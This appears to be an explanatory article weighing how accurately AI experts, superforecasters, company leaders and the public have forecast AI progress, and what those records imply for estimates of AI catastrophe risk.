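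Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. At that rate, something it placed 24 months after publication would arrive 27 to 34 months after publication. The scenario underestimated revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

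The estimate of 70% to 90% comes from Kokotajlo's own organisation, so the forecasters were grading their own work. They did publish their reasons, though, and a figure below 100% claims only modest success. The scenario also described the course of events they thought most likely, rather than their median date, and they thought events were more likely to run late than early. They therefore roughly expected a pace somewhat below 100%.

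Kokotajlo's record also suggests that people can forecast AI well without working at a frontier company. He wrote another scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, a year before he joined OpenAI, so he would not have seen unreleased models. Many readers later found it strikingly accurate about chatbots. He might still be an exception, since readers forget the many equally confident scenarios that proved wrong.

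### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the risks to humanity up to 2100 and answered many shorter-term questions. In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts on questions whose answers were known by then and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

The experts and superforecasters did differ on AI. During the tournament, participants gave a probability for each of several possible results on four measures of AI's ability. On average, the experts gave the results that occurred a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. One of those results was that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. The experts had thought this 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

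Superforecasters became known for forecasting elections, wars and other world events, where a good first guess is that things will go much as they usually have. That assumption works badly when a trend is accelerating. In early 2025, Todd writes, it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last or return to the older rate, and many of Todd's own forecasts fell halfway between the two. Todd had also misread the scale on which AI improves. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, so a comparable rise from 10% would be to 20% rather than 12%.

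Superforecasters have since changed their minds faster than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey on when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. If these forecasts are an improvement, the experts have lost the advantage they had in 2022, and a group's past record is not a safe guide to its next forecast.

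### How much the scores prove

Todd has a stake in the finding that hardly anyone was bullish enough, because it vindicates an article Todd published in March 2025. The article argued that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and many readers accused it of accepting the companies' hype uncritically. Todd also joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and so is among the people being scored. But Todd reported some personal misses, including the 7% on the maths problem, and the panel's forecasts and the benchmark results are published, so anyone can check most of the scoring.

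The ranking that puts company leaders closest to the truth is harder to check than the other results. The panellists answered questions that the institute had written in advance, with strict rules for deciding who was right. Leaders mostly made their predictions in interviews and essays, in phrases like "better than almost all humans", so somebody has to judge which statements to count and what they meant. Including Musk's prediction for the end of 2025 would make the leaders look worse than including only Amodei's on code.

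The choice of questions also favors people who expect fast progress, because AI companies work hardest to improve benchmarks and revenue. The companies' leaders have so far been less impressive at forecasting the wider economy. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Most forecasters expected no large effect on jobs or economic growth by now, and Todd accepts that they were right. Amodei's prediction runs to 2030, so it has not failed, but it has not come true yet.

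Even a carefully written forecasting question can exclude a closely related event. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This does not count under the institute's rules because the models had already been released.

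A more basic weakness is that all these scores cover a single period of about two years in which AI improved quickly, so anyone who always predicts fast progress looks good. That habit can also mislead, as when Musk told investors in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, and it had none. If AI had stalled in 2025, Todd's ranking might have been reversed, with the public first and the leaders last. Several accurate leaders also don't amount to several separate successes, because the same rapid progress made them all right.

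The closeness of the leaders' forecasts to the truth is still some evidence that they were reporting what they saw, because a leader who cared only about publicity could have chosen almost any exciting number. Suppose leaders who report what they see have a 60% chance of coming this close, and leaders who choose figures for effect have a 20% chance. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a listener who was evenly split between the two explanations should become 75% confident that the leaders were reporting what they saw. This moderate increase applies mainly to forecasts for the next year or two, where seeing unreleased models helps most.

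### Progress and danger are separate forecasts

Critics who allege hype say that AI leaders exaggerate both how fast AI will improve and how dangerous it is. The leaders' forecasting record weakens the first charge. It is only partly relevant to the second, because an extinction estimate depends on both a forecast of how capable AI will become and a judgement about what would happen then.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a panel in May and June 2026, gives the median expert's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

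| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If only these two kinds of future are possible and a listener gives rapid progress a 25% chance, the panel's figures imply that the listener should put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 4%. If the leaders' good record raises the listener's chance of rapid progress to 75%, that estimate becomes 8%. So the record can reasonably double the listener's estimate. It cannot show whether the risk given rapid progress, 10% in the last row, should instead be 50% or 0.1%, and that is where people disagree most. In the 2022 tournament, for example, AI experts and superforecasters scored about the same overall, but the experts had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%.

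In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel both said that faster progress leaves governments less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. Agreeing on the speed of progress would therefore not resolve their disagreement about the risk, and a good record of forecasting benchmarks does not show that someone can predict how governments will respond to a disaster.

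Some company staff still give estimates of danger well outside the panel's range. Evan Hubinger, for example, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's median expert gives only a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity will die by 2050, a much milder outcome. Hubinger's figure may also cover futures in which people survive but lose control, which the panel's question leaves out. The institute's post does not break the risk estimates down by type of expert, so it doesn't show whether the industry members' estimates were closer to Hubinger's.

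Someone can expect AI to do a great deal of good and still expect serious accidents along the way. Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, describes a "night and day" gap between the public's wariness and the optimism of AI insiders. Yet on the panel, experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 some AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the public gave 35%.

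Forecasts of these smaller disasters could eventually give people a track record on danger. The experts thought that such an event, if it ever happened, had a one in four chance of coming by 2031, which implies about a 15% chance overall of one by then. But if none has happened by that date, a forecaster who said 15% and one who said 2% will look almost equally accurate.
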